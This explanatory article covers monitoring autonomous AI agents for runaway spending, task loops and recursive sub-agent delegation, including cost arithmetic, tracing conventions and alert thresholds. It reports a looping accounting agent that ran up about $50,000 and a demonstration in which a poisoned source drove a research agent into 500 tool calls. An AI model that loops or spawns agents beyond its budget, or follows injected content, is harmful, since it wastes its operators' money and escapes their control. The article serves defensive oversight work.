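# Monitoring autonomous AI agents for abnormal behaviour: spending spikes, task loops and recursive delegation

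## How agents run, and how they fail without reporting an error

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through other software and reads the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, reconcile accounts and look things up, often for hours with nobody watching. Monitoring them means recording what they do and checking the record for abnormal behaviour, chiefly sudden jumps in spending, steps that repeat without progress, and agents that keep starting more agents. Some of the methods engineers have used for decades to monitor servers also work for agents, but a broken agent tends to keep running, unlike a broken server, which tends to stop or return errors.

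### One task, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to check last month's invoices from a courier firm against the company's delivery records and list any overcharges. The program around the model first sends the model a block of text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the employee's request. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers charge by the token. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to outside software, in this case to fetch the invoices. The program fetches them and adds them to the text. A model call and the actions it leads to make up one turn.

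On the second turn the model receives the whole text again, with the invoices added, and requests the delivery records. On the third it finds a fuel surcharge on a dozen invoices. Whether the surcharge is legitimate depends on a sixty-page contract, so the agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to find the surcharge clause. The sub-agent takes several turns of its own and returns two lines. On the fourth turn the agent runs a short script that recalculates the charges. On the fifth the model writes the list of overcharges and makes no tool call, which the program treats as the end. Everything from the request to the list is one run.

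*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle of reasoning, calling tools, observing results and updating the stored state, which repeats until the task is complete or a limit ends the run. In many agents, the model's own output determines whether the task is complete. In one example, from an open-source project called bisheng, the code kept calling the model as long as its replies ended in a tool request, and it set no local cap on calls, turns or time. If every reply had ended in a request for another web search, the loop would have kept running.

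### Why long runs cost so much

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the history on every turn, as the bisheng code did. The history gets longer each time.

Say every turn adds *a* tokens. The first turn sends *a* tokens, the second 2*a*, the third 3*a*, and so on up to *n* times *a* on turn *n*. The total input over the run is

*a* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *a* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

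With *a* = 2,000, and an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, the formula gives these totals:

| Turns | Input on the last turn | Total input over the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 tokens | 110,000 tokens | $0.55 |
| 20 | 40,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens | $2.10 |
| 50 | 100,000 tokens | 2.55 million tokens | $12.75 |
| 100 | 200,000 tokens | 10.1 million tokens | $50.50 |

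Multiplying the number of turns by ten multiplies token use by about 92. Over a hundred turns, the agent adds only 200,000 tokens of new text, and the other 9.9 million tokens are repeated text.

Each turn uses a fixed number of tokens more than the last, so the total grows with the square of the number of turns, and doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples its cost. People often describe this growth as exponential. An engineering post published by CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes a looping agent as burning tokens "geometrically", which would mean that each turn uses a fixed multiple of the tokens used in the turn before. If the input doubled every turn from a start of 2,000 tokens, turn 30 alone would take more than a trillion tokens. With quadratic growth, a run that has gone twenty turns too far is expensive but not ruinous, so there is still time to react.

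Prompt caching and input limits both reduce the cost of long runs. With prompt caching, providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100-turn run would cost as much as 1.19 million full-price tokens instead of 10.1 million. It would still cost about forty times as much as the 10-turn run with the same discount, so cost would still grow faster than the number of turns. Every model also has a maximum input length. Once the history reaches it, the program has to cut or summarise old material. After that, each turn costs about the same and the total rises in a straight line.

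The cost of a real run can also rise faster than the formula gives, because turns vary in size. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, gives an example in its 2026 list for language-model applications. In the passage quoted in SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, the cost of a turn rises from roughly $0.001 on the first to about $0.50 by turn 100. Turns of equal size would give a 100-fold rise, but this one is 500-fold, so the later turns must be adding more text than the early ones. OWASP also points out that no single request in such a session triggers a rate limit. Each request is within its budget, but their total cost is too high.

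### The accounting agent

The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes what Google's security consultants saw in the field. According to Help Net Security's summary, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made over 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) within an hour. The calls resulted in a cloud bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. Help Net Security presents this as a case of weak controls causing damage without an attacker.

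Help Net Security doesn't say what triggered the incident, but Churchill (2026) does in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. According to Churchill, a global financial-services provider had given the agent the job of reconciling anomalies in its ledger, with direct read and write access to the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry). The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, and the agent kept retrying the correction. Churchill attributes these details to Mandiant's report and says he added no figures of his own. The account is plausible, but it is secondhand and comes from the blog of a company that runs agents, so the null value is less certain than the call count and the bill.

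Spending $50,000 on 15,000 calls comes to about $3.30 a call, which is a lot for one model call. At $5 per million tokens, $3.30 would buy some 660,000 tokens of input, so either the agent was resending a very long history or the calls went to a more expensive model or service. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill specifies which. Because this happened in under an hour, the agent spent at least $830 a minute and made more than four calls a second. One agent taking turns in sequence is usually slower than that, which suggests that many calls ran in parallel. This fits Churchill's description of each attempt as a fresh burst of paid calls.

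The quadratic formula probably explains only part of this bill, and the number of calls could account for much of the rest. An agent can become expensive by making larger calls or by making many more of them, so a monitor that tracks only call size or only call count will miss some failures.

### Why the usual charts look healthy

Operators of ordinary software ask whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests fail. CNCF's post contrasts these with questions about agents, such as why one task cost much more than usual or why the agent called the same tool repeatedly. An agent can overspend or repeat calls in this way while uptime, response time and error rate all look normal.

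A runaway agent can lower the error rate. If a company's systems handle 100,000 requests an hour and 1,000 fail, the error rate is 1%. If an agent then adds 15,000 calls, and each counts as a success because the provider received a valid request and returned a valid reply, the error rate falls to 0.87%. Average response time is no better as a guide, because it doesn't reflect the number of calls. Fifteen thousand calls of four seconds each have the same average as fifteen such calls. The agent's growing history does slow the model somewhat, but hardly enough to stand out on a chart where healthy calls already vary a good deal.

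If Churchill's account is right, the formatting tool failed over and over. Agent software commonly passes a tool's failure back to the model as text, so that the model can try something else. This design is sensible and often works, but it also means that a tool can fail a thousand times in a run that the surrounding software still treats as in progress. Counting failures separately for each tool, as CNCF's post recommends, would have had a fair chance of revealing the problem.

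It would not help when every tool works. In the courier invoice example, the agent might search the delivery records under an old account number. The database correctly returns an empty list, so the model rewords the search and gets another empty list. After forty searches, no component has failed and each request has been quick and well formed, but the employee still has no list of overcharges.

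Billing data would show these failures, but only after a delay. InfoQ (2026) reported that Amazon's activity log records a call to a model, or the start of a new virtual machine, within minutes, while the cost appears in the billing data a day later. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, a warning five minutes into the failure would have come after about $4,200 had been spent, while a warning based on next-day billing data would have come after the full $50,000.

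Security teams therefore need figures that describe behaviour, and developers have to supply them. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) advises these teams to ask for the sequence of tools that each agent uses, and to raise an alert on sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens. A gradual rise is not enough for an alert, because the ratio climbs in any long run, healthy or not, as the history grows every turn and the replies stay about the same length.

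### Malfunction and multiplication

Agent systems can go wrong through *malfunction* or *multiplication*. In a malfunction, a run goes wrong, as when an agent gets stuck on a null value or searches forty times under a defunct account number. In multiplication, more agents or machines are running than anyone intended. Either can happen without the other. For example, a single malfunctioning agent can waste $50,000, and fifty sub-agents can all do careful, useful work on a question that needed only two.

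Agent activity can multiply without an attacker or a fault in any one agent. Forcepoint, a security software vendor, argues in research covered by TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* that one simple-looking request can set off tens or hundreds of operations. Forcepoint sells protection against this problem, so its claim should be treated with some caution, but the mechanism is real. If an agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, two steps of delegation produce twelve extra agents. Growth can be exponential in this case, unlike in a single long run.

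The worst failures combine the two. An agent that can't finish its task starts helpers, which run into the same obstacle and start helpers of their own.

Three warning signs recur in accounts of these failures:

- A spending spike is a rise in cost well above what is normal for that agent and that kind of task. It can come from malfunction or multiplication, or from neither: a thief with a stolen access key ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours in a case described in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026).
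- A task loop is a series of repeated turns that bring the task no nearer to completion. It is direct evidence of malfunction, provided that someone can tell a loop from honest persistence.
- Recursive delegation is sub-agents starting further sub-agents. It is the usual route to multiplication, although a single agent that rents virtual machines in a loop gets there too.

Spending spikes, task loops and recursive delegation can all be normal. Some tasks cost more than others, code can fail its tests several times before it is right, and sub-agents often exist to split up big jobs. Hou and colleagues write that loops are common in agent programs and often legitimate, and that the danger is a costly loop with no effective bound.

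### Alerts and hard limits

An alert notifies someone, whereas software enforces a hard limit by stopping or blocking work. At many companies, the budget is only an email alert.

Churchill would put a hard limit in front of every paid action. If the next call would take the run over its budget or permitted rate, the call is blocked, the agent halts and a person is paged. He imagines the accounting agent stopping at call 200, which would be $660 at $3.30 a call. SC Media describes a small Forcepoint demonstration of the same idea, in which a research agent read a poisoned source that kept suggesting new subtopics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on recursion depth and an automatic cut-off for excessive fan-out (the number of new tasks branching off at once), it made one call, for $0.02. Forcepoint chose the 500-call cap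 for the demonstration, so the ratio between the two results is not meaningful, but the demonstration does show that the mechanism works on a case built to trigger it.

Churchill goes further and dismisses alerts for a failure this fast, arguing that the run is over by the time a spending alert fires. That is true of alerts based on billing data, but not of all alerts. If an alert on the number of calls had fired after five minutes and somebody had stopped the agent ten minutes later, the damage would have been limited to about $12,500. CNCF's post takes a better approach, which is to put hard limits first, because an agent working in parallel can use up a budget in seconds, and to use alerts to catch the slower failures that never reach a limit.

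A hard limit low enough to stop every runaway agent will also stop some long runs that were about to succeed. The limit also has to cover the step that repeats. Most agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, provide a limit; OpenAI's kit stops a run with an error when it exceeds a maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues note that developers leave such limits out, set them to ineffective values or place them outside the path that loops. Separate limits for each agent also fail to cap the total when agents delegate. If each agent is limited to twenty turns, an agent with ten sub-agents can use 220 turns in total without any of them exceeding its limit. To enforce a limit on the whole job, the software needs a running count of calls, cost and live agents across all eleven while they are working.

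## Recording what each agent does and what it costs

A running total of a job's cost, including its sub-agents, requires an entry for every model call, tool call and delegation. These entries are easy to write, but the cost figures will be wrong if any entry is missing the identifier that ties it to its job.

### The minimum record

The list below is roughly the minimum a company needs to record to find out which agent went out of control, whose job it was running, what it was doing and how much it cost.

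| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Two runs of the same agent blur into one |
| Agent identifier and version | A cost jump caused by an update looks random |
| Parent identifier | Sub-agents look like separate jobs |
| Task owner | An alert has nobody to go to |
| Model | Nobody can price the tokens |
| Tokens by type (fresh input, cached input, cache writes, output) | Cost estimates can be several times too high |
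| Price at the time of the call | Old runs change cost when the provider changes its prices |
| Tool name, arguments and result | Forty useful searches look like forty repeats |
| Start and end times | Nobody can count how many agents were live at once |

Each type of token needs its own count because prices differ by type. Suppose a call sends 100,000 input tokens, and the provider serves 90,000 of them from its cache at a tenth of the normal price. If the normal price is $5 per million tokens, the 10,000 fresh tokens cost $0.05 and the cached ones $0.045, for a total of $0.095. A monitor that priced all 100,000 at the full rate would record $0.50, and this kind of error is largest in long runs.

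### Traces and spans

Engineers keep these entries in a trace, the ordered record of everything done in a run, including the work of its sub-agents. A trace consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call. A span holds its start and end times, its own identifier, the trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent span. In the courier invoice example, the root span covers the whole run. Its child spans cover the model calls, fetching the invoices, and the sub-agent that looked up the surcharge clause. The sub-agent's own calls are one level further down. CNCF's post describes the same nesting, which lets engineers follow a task from one agent to the next.

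The standard software from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, sends each span only when it ends. The root span therefore arrives last, and it may never arrive if the agent is stuck in a loop. To detect a loop while it is running, a monitor has to add up the finished child spans as they come in instead of waiting for the complete trace.

CNCF's post also recommends holding spans in memory and sending them in batches, so that no tool waits for the monitoring system. If that system is unreachable, the company loses records but the agents keep working. That's sensible for records, but a hard limit can't depend on them because some may be missing.

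### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines shared field names so different monitoring products can read the same trace. It has separate spans for calling an agent on a remote service, calling one inside the same program, and running a workflow of several agents. The fields cover the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model, and the input, output and cached tokens. The input count should already include cached tokens, so a cost script that adds the cached count to it counts those tokens twice.

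Very little of this is compulsory. A span for calling a remote agent must name the operation and the provider, but token counts are only "recommended", so a product can follow the conventions without emitting them. Software leaves out prompts and replies unless somebody opts in. The tables for agent spans have no field for price, task owner or parent agent. Price and owner need custom fields. To find the parent agent, software has to trace back from the sub-agent's span through its parent spans until it reaches another agent's span.

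The document's example of an agent identifier is the ID of an OpenAI assistant, a stored configuration that can serve many runs at once. Ten live copies could share one identifier, so counting live agents requires a separate identifier for each run.

None of the fields specific to generative AI is final. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 of the conventions reorganised chat history and renamed the provider field; version 1.40 added cached tokens, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens (text the model writes while working towards an answer) and split the agent span in two. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the generative-AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August that repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release.

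Old and new names coexist in the meantime, because OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing products to keep emitting the old version by default and offer the new one as an option. One team's spans may record the provider in `gen_ai.system` and another's in `gen_ai.provider.name`. A cost query that uses only one of these names misses the spans that use the other, without any warning.

Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, reports that in practice such mismatches leave the dashboard showing zeros and no errors. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked more than a dozen tools in May 2026. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including token counts. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each one its own. Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework were among the best. The ranking is personal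 and products change, but Groves's advice to inspect the raw spans will stay useful for longer. For a spending monitor, a false zero is about the worst error possible, because a runaway run then appears to cost nothing. A simple test is to run one job with a known token count and check whether the monitor reports the same number.

### Adding up cost across a delegation tree

Suppose the invoice agent hands out more of its work. The root agent starts sub-agent A to read the contract and sub-agent B to compare the invoices with the delivery records. B finds parcels with no record and starts sub-agent C to search the courier's website. If *c*(*v*) is what agent *v* spends on its own calls, the total for *v* and everything below it is

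*T*(*v*) = *c*(*v*) + the sum of *T*(*w*) over every agent *w* that *v* started.

With some made-up costs, the calculation runs from the bottom of the tree upwards:

| Agent | Parent | Own cost | Total including agents below |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| B | Root | $0.50 | $5.30 |
| A | Root | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Root | none | $0.40 | $6.00 |

Without its parent identifier, C becomes the root of its own tree. The invoice job then appears to cost $1.20, and a second job with no known owner appears to cost $4.80. The real job would trigger an alert set at $5 a job, but neither of the two apparent jobs would. The day's total is still $6.00, so anyone who checks only the total will miss the error. The average cost per job halves, which will distort any baseline built on it.

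If B loses its parent identifier instead, C stays attached to B and the two pieces cost $0.70 and $5.30. The alert fires this time, but it points to a job that nobody recognises.

Parent identifiers are easiest to lose when an agent starts another one outside its own program, for example over the network, through a queue or with a shell command. The first agent then has to pass on the trace and parent identifiers. The Trace Context web standard defines a header for this, and Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, include it. A shell command has no such header, so a developer has to pass the identifiers some other way. Counting root spans is a decent way to detect lost identifiers. If the count jumps while the number of requests from employees doesn't, a link has probably broken.

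The conventions allow token counts on agent spans as well as on model calls, so a script that adds up every span may count the same tokens twice. The sum should include only the model calls and any charges for paid tools.

### Four places to collect the data

| Place | Captures | Misses | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Turns, tool arguments and results, delegation | Anything outside the framework, including agents started by scripts | Seconds |
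| Model gateway | Model, tokens, response time and errors for every call routed through it | Local tools, planning, calls that bypass it | Seconds |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | Token counts, prices, sub-agents inside one program | Seconds |
| Provider's bill | Everything the provider charges for | Runs, delegation, other companies' charges | Minutes to days |

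A model gateway is a relay through which a company routes all its model calls, so developers don't have to add cost tracking to each agent separately, and the gateway is a natural place for a hard limit. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, concedes that a gateway alone doesn't produce a complete agent trace.

Operating system logs are the fallback when an agent's own records are wrong or missing. If an agent writes a script that launches a second agent, the operating system can log the new program even though the framework has no span for it. But traffic to the model provider is encrypted, so without special tooling the log shows connections and bytes but not token counts. Ten sub-agents running inside one program also appear as a single process.

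Most companies should probably start with the framework and the gateway together, partly because the records of each can be checked against the other. If the gateway counts more tokens than the agents' traces contain, some agent is running without records. If the provider bills for more tokens than the gateway counted, some calls are bypassing the gateway, possibly because someone has stolen a key.

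### Why the bill is only a backstop

Providers differ in how quickly they report usage. According to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, data usually appears within five minutes of a request, though sometimes later. Customers can get token counts by the minute, split by model, workspace or access key, but dollar costs come only as daily totals, grouped by workspace or description. A company that gives each agent its own key can therefore estimate each agent's recent spending by multiplying tokens by prices, but it can't do this for individual runs. The usage and cost figures also don't match exactly, because charges for running code appear only in the cost data, and the cost data leaves out Anthropic's Priority Tier. Anthropic now calls these interfaces legacy and recommends a newer one for new integrations.

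AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is much slower. Its anomaly detector runs about three times a day on cost data that can be 24 hours old, and AWS warns that detection can take up to 24 hours after the usage. The detector used to compare an unfinished day with the totals for whole days, so a spike early in the day might not stand out until much later. It now compares full 24-hour windows (AWS, 2025), but the underlying data is as late as before. Vantage, a cost-reporting service, hides the latest two days of spending by default because the providers' figures for those days are often incomplete.

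Even if billing data arrived faster, it would not show how much each run spent. If a stuck run wastes $200 in a workspace that normally spends $10,000 a day, the total rises by 2%, which is probably less than the normal variation from one day to the next.

The bill is useful because it includes calls nobody recorded. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* sensibly uses it only as a backstop, with a cost tag for each agent, to catch gradual cost increases that don't show up in operational data.

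### Storage, sampling and private data

Storing the full text of every call gets expensive, as long runs do, because each model call's span repeats the whole history. In the earlier 100-turn run, the spans would hold 10.1 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes at four bytes a token, of which only 0.8 megabytes is new text. At 1,000 such runs a day, the company would store 40 gigabytes a day, or 0.8 if it saved each message once and had later spans point to it. Identifiers, token counts, prices and times take up perhaps a kilobyte per span, which is small enough to keep for every run.

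Those figures should go in the traces, but some of them don't belong in the metrics database that feeds live charts. This kind of database keeps a separate series for every combination of labels. Forty agents and 25 tools make at most 1,000 series, but also labelling each figure with its run adds thousands more every day. CNCF warns in its post that this can crash the server.

Many monitoring systems keep only a random sample of traces to save storage. This works for measuring typical response times, but it's a poor way to find rare failures. If the software keeps 1% of traces and five runs go bad in a month, the chance that it keeps none of them is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Sampling also makes cost totals unreliable. If 9,999 runs cost $1 each and one costs $5,000, the true total is about $15,000. Scaling up from a 1% sample usually gives about $10,000, but if the sample includes the $5,000 run,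 it gives about $510,000.

It's better to keep the numbers for every run and sample only the text, saving all of the text once a run passes a set cost or number of turns, than to keep only the expensive runs. A run's cost isn't known when it starts, and OpenTelemetry's list of fields that should be available for sampling at that point includes the operation, provider and model, but not cost. Waiting until runs end to choose which to keep means holding every unfinished run in memory, including the runaway ones. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a related design, in which lightweight statistical checks filter ordinary traffic and a more intensive analysis examines only the flagged sessions.

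The recorded text also contains the private data. A trace of the invoice job would contain the names and addresses in the delivery records, and possibly a database password if a tool printed one in an error message. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to include personal data. Wang advises companies to decide, before they turn on text recording, what to filter, how long to keep the text and who may read it. CNCF's post recommends cleaning tool outputs before logging them, since people will search those logs during an incident.

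Leaving the text out of the logs makes some failures harder to find. Forty searches under a defunct account number appear as forty entries that name only the search tool. Google Cloud's detector requires recorded prompts and responses, so a company that refuses to keep them can't use it. A partial solution is to store a keyed hash of the tool arguments, a short code computed from the text and a secret key. Identical arguments give identical codes, so exact repeats show up without revealing the account number. If the hash had no key, anyone with the logs could hash every possible account number and look for a match. A reworded search gets a different code, so the hash won't catch an agent that keeps rephrasing the same hopeless query.

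## Measuring normal spending and detecting spikes

Deciding which costs are normal is harder for agents than for most software, because two healthy runs of the same agent on the same task can cost quite different amounts.

### How much healthy spending varies

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a public test set that includes tests to check each fix. Each model tried each bug four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same bug. On average, though, a model's most expensive attempt at a bug cost only about twice as much as its cheapest.

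When Bai and colleagues ranked each set of four attempts at a bug by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 bugs that all of them failed to fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. High cost is therefore only a weak sign of trouble, because the most expensive attempts still succeeded about as often as the second and third cheapest.

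*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured the variation between repeats more closely, using one model (Kimi K3), five bugs and 2,700 runs. Each combination of bug, task description and thinking effort was repeated fifteen times. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, meaning that about two thirds of repeats cost between about 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. In groups of four runs, that spread would make the most expensive run cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the twofold gap in the larger study. It could not produce a 30-fold gap, so a few runs must lie far outside the usual pattern. Some of those are presumably stuck agents rather than healthy variation.

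Token use varies far more between tasks than between repeats of one task. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models on 100 contest problems in four programming languages. The choice of problem accounted for 73% to 97% of the variation in token use, depending on the model. The paper reports medians because a few hard problems inflate the averages.

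Spending also varies from person to person. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the code), the 90th percentile of token spend was 39 to 240 times the 10th. These engineers direct their agents themselves, so much of this spread reflects how heavily each person chooses to use agents. Differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly tokens. A company that monitors spending by user should therefore compare each person with their own past weeks, because a comparison with colleagues would mostly flag heavy users.

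### Estimating the cost in advance

Monitoring would be simpler if the cost of a task were known in advance, but agents predicted their own token use poorly in tests by Bai and colleagues. Each agent inspected the code and then estimated how many tokens it would use. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so the estimates explained about 15% of the variance. Every model also guessed too low, so a hard limit based on these estimates would stop many tasks that were running normally. For Sonnet 4.5, estimating cost about a third as much as the task itself, and for two older Sonnet models it cost more than twice as much as the task.

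Human judgement is not much better at predicting token use. Of the bugs that experts expected to take a developer more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average for bugs they expected to take under 15 minutes.

A trial run predicts cost better than either. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four tasks, the typical error was 161%. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 gave a budget that covered the average cost in 90% of the combinations of description and effort. Five tasks and one model are weak evidence for that number, but the method is cheap to repeat. For a recurring job such as the monthly invoice check, the previous months' runs serve as trials.

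The same studies identify several harmless changes that shift costs:

- Replacing a full task description with a brief story about what the user wants raised costs by about 30% on average in Smékal's experiment, and by 13% to 115% depending on the task.
- Turning the model's thinking effort from low to maximum raised the typical cost of a run from $0.12 to $0.56.
- Writing in OCaml, a less common programming language, took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens as writing in Python, according to Wu and colleagues.
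- On the same 500 bugs, Sonnet 4.5 used an average of 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5.

A monitor that doesn't record the model and the effort setting will report some of these changes as faults.

### Testing AWS's thresholds

AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting any threshold, because detectors with too little history produce so many false alarms that people stop trusting them. It advises a warning at two standard deviations above normal and a critical alert at three. For agents, it also suggests starting with thresholds of five times the session average for tokens, three times the normal rate for tool calls, twice the historical average for the cost of a workflow with several agents, and a doubling of stored memory within an hour. It calls these reasonable initial values but gives no measured false-alarm rates for them.

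Using a baseline period is good advice, but measuring spikes in standard deviations is more of a problem. "Three standard deviations" means "almost never", as most people assume, only if costs follow a bell curve. Run costs can't fall below zero but can rise a long way, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the costs form a bell curve, usually fits better.

Suppose the median run costs $2 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of cost is 1. About two thirds of runs then cost between $0.74 and $5.44. The mean and standard deviation in dollars are

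mean = 2 × e^(1/2) = $3.30

standard deviation = 3.30 × √(e − 1) = $4.32.

Three standard deviations above the mean is 3.30 + 3 × 4.32 = $16.26. The natural logarithm of 16.26/2 is 2.10, so this threshold is 2.10 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. Of healthy runs, 1.8% exceed it, compared with 0.13% if spending followed a bell curve. A company with 1,000 runs an hour would get about 18 false alarms an hour instead of the one or two it expected.

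| Threshold | Cost of a run at the line | Healthy runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × mean | $6.59 | 11.6% |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | $11.94 | 3.7% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | $16.26 | 1.8% |
| 5 × mean | $16.49 | 1.7% |
| 99th percentile | $20.48 | 1.0% |
| 3 standard deviations on the log scale | $40.17 | 0.13% |
| 99.9th percentile | $43.96 | 0.1% |

If AWS's multiple of five applies to the cost of a run, it gives almost the same threshold as three standard deviations, so using both adds nothing here. A threshold of twice the average would flag more than one healthy run in nine, but that result depends on the mix of work. If the same workflow runs every night and its cost varies by Smékal's factor of 1.34, only 0.6% of healthy runs exceed twice the average. For that workflow, a threshold of five times the average would almost never cause a false alarm, but a stuck run could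 waste four times the normal cost before triggering an alert.

### Quantiles and log-scale thresholds

Setting the alert threshold at a quantile of past costs, such as the cost that only 1% of runs exceeded, avoids assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. It also sets the false-alarm rate directly, as long as future runs resemble past ones. But high quantiles need a lot of data. In a sample of 1,000 runs, only one lies above the 99.9th percentile, so the threshold depends on one or two unusual runs.

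The other way is to take the logarithm of every cost, find the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and convert the result back to dollars. If *m* is the median cost and *s* the standard deviation of the logarithms, the line is

*m* × e^(3*s*).

With *m* = $2 and *s* = 1, that gives $40.17. This method uses every run to estimate two numbers, so it works with a few hundred runs. Smékal also provides some direct support, since the spread in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost across all the settings in the experiment. One multiplier can therefore suit both cheap and expensive tasks, whereas a fixed margin such as $10 would be far too loose for a 50-cent task and too tight for a $50 one.

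With a log scale, a bad run in the baseline also shifts the alert threshold less. Suppose one of the 1,000 baseline runs was a runaway that cost $5,000. A threshold set at the mean plus three standard deviations would rise from $16 to about $482, so the monitor would miss nearly every later runaway. The threshold calculated on the log scale would rise only from $40 to $44.

Very cheap runs can push the threshold for a spike too high by inflating the standard deviation of the logarithms. In the JetBrains data, an engineer-week at the 90th percentile used 5.3 times the median number of tokens, while one at the 10th percentile used a twentieth of the median. A threshold three standard deviations above the median is about 235 times the median if the estimate uses both tails, but about 50 times if it uses only the upper tail. Agents that crash a few seconds after starting would distort a run-level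 baseline in the same way. Estimating the standard deviation from the upper tail alone avoids this. The estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median, divided by 1.28, which is the distance between those two points on a standard bell curve.

Raising the threshold from $16 to $40 lets each runaway agent waste another $24 before the alert. The accounting agent, at $830 a minute, would spend that in less than two seconds. A slow agent would take much longer, but $24 is still small compared with the cost of having people investigate the 17 extra false alarms an hour at the $16 threshold. How many false alarms a team should accept depends on how rare real failures are.

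### A baseline for each kind of task

A $40 alert threshold makes sense for a mixed collection of jobs, but it is nearly useless for a job that normally costs 50 cents, because a stuck run could cost 80 times that amount without triggering an alert. If one standard deviation on the log scale is a factor of 1.34 for repeats of that job, three standard deviations are a factor of 1.34³, or about 2.4, which would put the threshold at $1.20.

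Keeping a separate baseline for each combination of agent, task type, model and effort setting leaves too few runs in each to estimate a 99.9th percentile. Forty agents with five task types, three models and three effort settings make 1,800 combinations. At 1,000 runs an hour, two weeks of data contain 336,000 runs, or about 190 per combination on average, and the rarer combinations would have only a handful.

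A better approach is to estimate the typical cost separately for each combination and use the same multiplier for all of them. In Smékal's experiment, the spread between repeats stayed between 1.29 and 1.40 however the task was described. With a spread like that, twenty runs are enough to estimate the typical cost to within about 7%.

A multiplier of 2.4 is too low to start with. Agents solved four of the five bugs in that experiment at least 98% of the time, and few companies give their agents such manageable work. The 30-fold gaps in the larger study also suggest that some runs will far exceed the threshold. About four or five times the typical cost seems a safer starting point, which companies can lower once a few weeks of alerts have shown how many were false. AWS's multiple of five is much easier to defend when the average covers a single kind of task.

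### Why fleet totals hide one bad run

Many companies watch only the total, such as spending per hour across all agents. Take 1,000 runs an hour from the same lognormal distribution. The average total is $3,297. Random highs and lows partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of runs:

4.32 × √1,000 = $137.

Three standard deviations are then about $410, so in an average hour a single bad run would have to cost about that much, or 205 times the median, to trigger the alert. A run that wasted $200 would trigger it only about 6% of the time. In practice, the number of runs won't stay at 1,000. If it varies randomly from hour to hour, the margin grows to about $516, and daily and weekly cycles widen it further unless the baseline allows for them.

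Splitting total spending by agent makes spikes easier to detect. For an agent that does ten runs an hour, three standard deviations are only $41. Monitoring each run separately works even better.

Fleet totals are useful for detecting small changes that affect every run. If every run becomes 15% more expensive, a $2 run costs $2.30, which wouldn't trigger any run-level threshold, but the hourly total rises by $495 and exceeds the alert threshold in most hours. The bell curve is also a fair approximation for a total of 1,000 runs, so AWS's two and three standard deviations work much better here than they do for single runs.

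### Total, rate and cost per result

The simplest check compares a run's total cost so far with a threshold, but it misses agents that waste money slowly. A stuck agent that makes one 5-cent call a minute takes almost seven hours to reach a $20 threshold.

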